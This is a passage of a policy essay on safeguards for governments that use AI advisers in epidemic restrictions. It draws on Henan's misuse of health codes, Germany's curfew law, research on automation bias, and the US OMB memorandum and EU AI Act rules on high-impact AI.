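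Local staff first blamed database errors, and the city's hotline denied that the city had issued the codes, according to Global Times. Some codes turned green again before their owners had taken a test, which is hard to explain if they had turned red for a medical reason. The city's own disciplinary investigators then found that officials had ordered the red codes. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that two senior members of the city's epidemic command made the decision and told three others to carry it out. The officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were already in Zhengzhou.

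Zhang (2022) reports in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* that authorities punished all five and that a national health official said the codes must be used only to control the epidemic. Two weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again, according to Feng (2022) in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*.

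The Henan system was dangerous because it could restrict someone's movement without recording a reason. No epidemic estimate was wrong, so better calibration or drift alarms would not have helped. If the software had required a positive test or a recorded contact for each red code, the officials would have had to forge 1,317 records. If it had also shown people the reason, they could have challenged it at the station.

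### Safeguards for an AI adviser

Restrictions can start small and grow with the evidence. Germany's law did this to some extent, with a curfew above an incidence of 100 and school closures above 165. It also required three days above the threshold, so that a single odd figure could not trigger a curfew. But this meant the curfew began four days after the first high figure, by which time cases would have risen by about 50% if they had been doubling weekly.

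An expiry date on a restriction is perhaps the most useful safeguard, because the government must then justify the restriction again with newer data. It works best if renewal requires new evidence, such as a household survey, and not just a new run of the same model.

A named person should make each decision. Germany is still arguing about who decided to keep its official risk rating high in February 2022. The preface to a question in the Bundestag quotes the health minister, Karl Lauterbach, saying that the Robert Koch Institute gave recommendations while political responsibility lay with the ministry. It also quotes the ministry saying that it had decided together with the institute. The questioners dispute this, citing the institute's minutes. An AI adviser would make it easier still to blur responsibility, so a government should keep the advice and the decision in separate records, each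 with a time and a name.

But an official who signs a decision may not have examined the AI's advice. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A minister with no training in epidemiology would probably be at least as easy to mislead. Officials could protect themselves a little by writing down a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice.

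When governments publish their reasons for a restriction, other people can find the mistakes. MODUS-COVID recommends that governments disclose their central goals and planned measures. If a decision is based on a model, they should also publish the estimate with its range, the assumed effect of the measure and the threshold for acting, so that critics can redo the calculation with their own figures.

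Independent review also has to be fast. The civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged the German curfew on 24 April 2021, the day after it took effect. The court refused to suspend the curfew in a decision that came within two weeks, but the full ruling took seven months. A standing panel of statisticians with access to the data could check an estimate within days, though only a court could strike down the measure. The panel would have to be independent, unlike the reviewers in Henan, who belonged to the same city's party organisation as the officials they reviewed.

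### American and European rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how US federal agencies use AI and sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An AI adviser that recommended a federal quarantine order would fit this definition if officials relied mainly on its recommendation.

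Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its users, build in fail-safes and offer a consistent way to appeal, according to FedScoop. They must stop using it if they can't adequately reduce its risks. They can waive some of these practices but must publish each waiver with a justification, according to National Law Review.

The memorandum has large gaps. An agency could argue that an estimate was only one of many considerations, and so not a principal basis for its decision. FedScoop found that some agencies had reclassified their systems when the deadline arrived, and that a few appeared to have missed it. The memorandum exempts AI in national security systems and creates no rights for the public, so someone under quarantine could not sue over a breach. It also does not bind state governors, who issued most of America's stay-at-home orders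 in 2020.

The EU's AI Act is binding and imposes stricter duties, but most of the relevant ones do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, the Act requires developers of general-purpose language models to document them and bans a few practices such as social scoring, but neither rule requires a health ministry to test an AI system that advises it on epidemics.

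From December 2027, the EU will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and design for human oversight, including ways to make users aware of over-reliance. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The list of high-risk uses that the EU adopted in 2024 includes sorting emergency calls and emergency patients, and assessing the health risk posed by a person entering a country, which might cover a successor to Greece's Eva. The list does not clearly include a program that estimates how many people in a district are infected, even if a district-wide curfew depends on the estimate.
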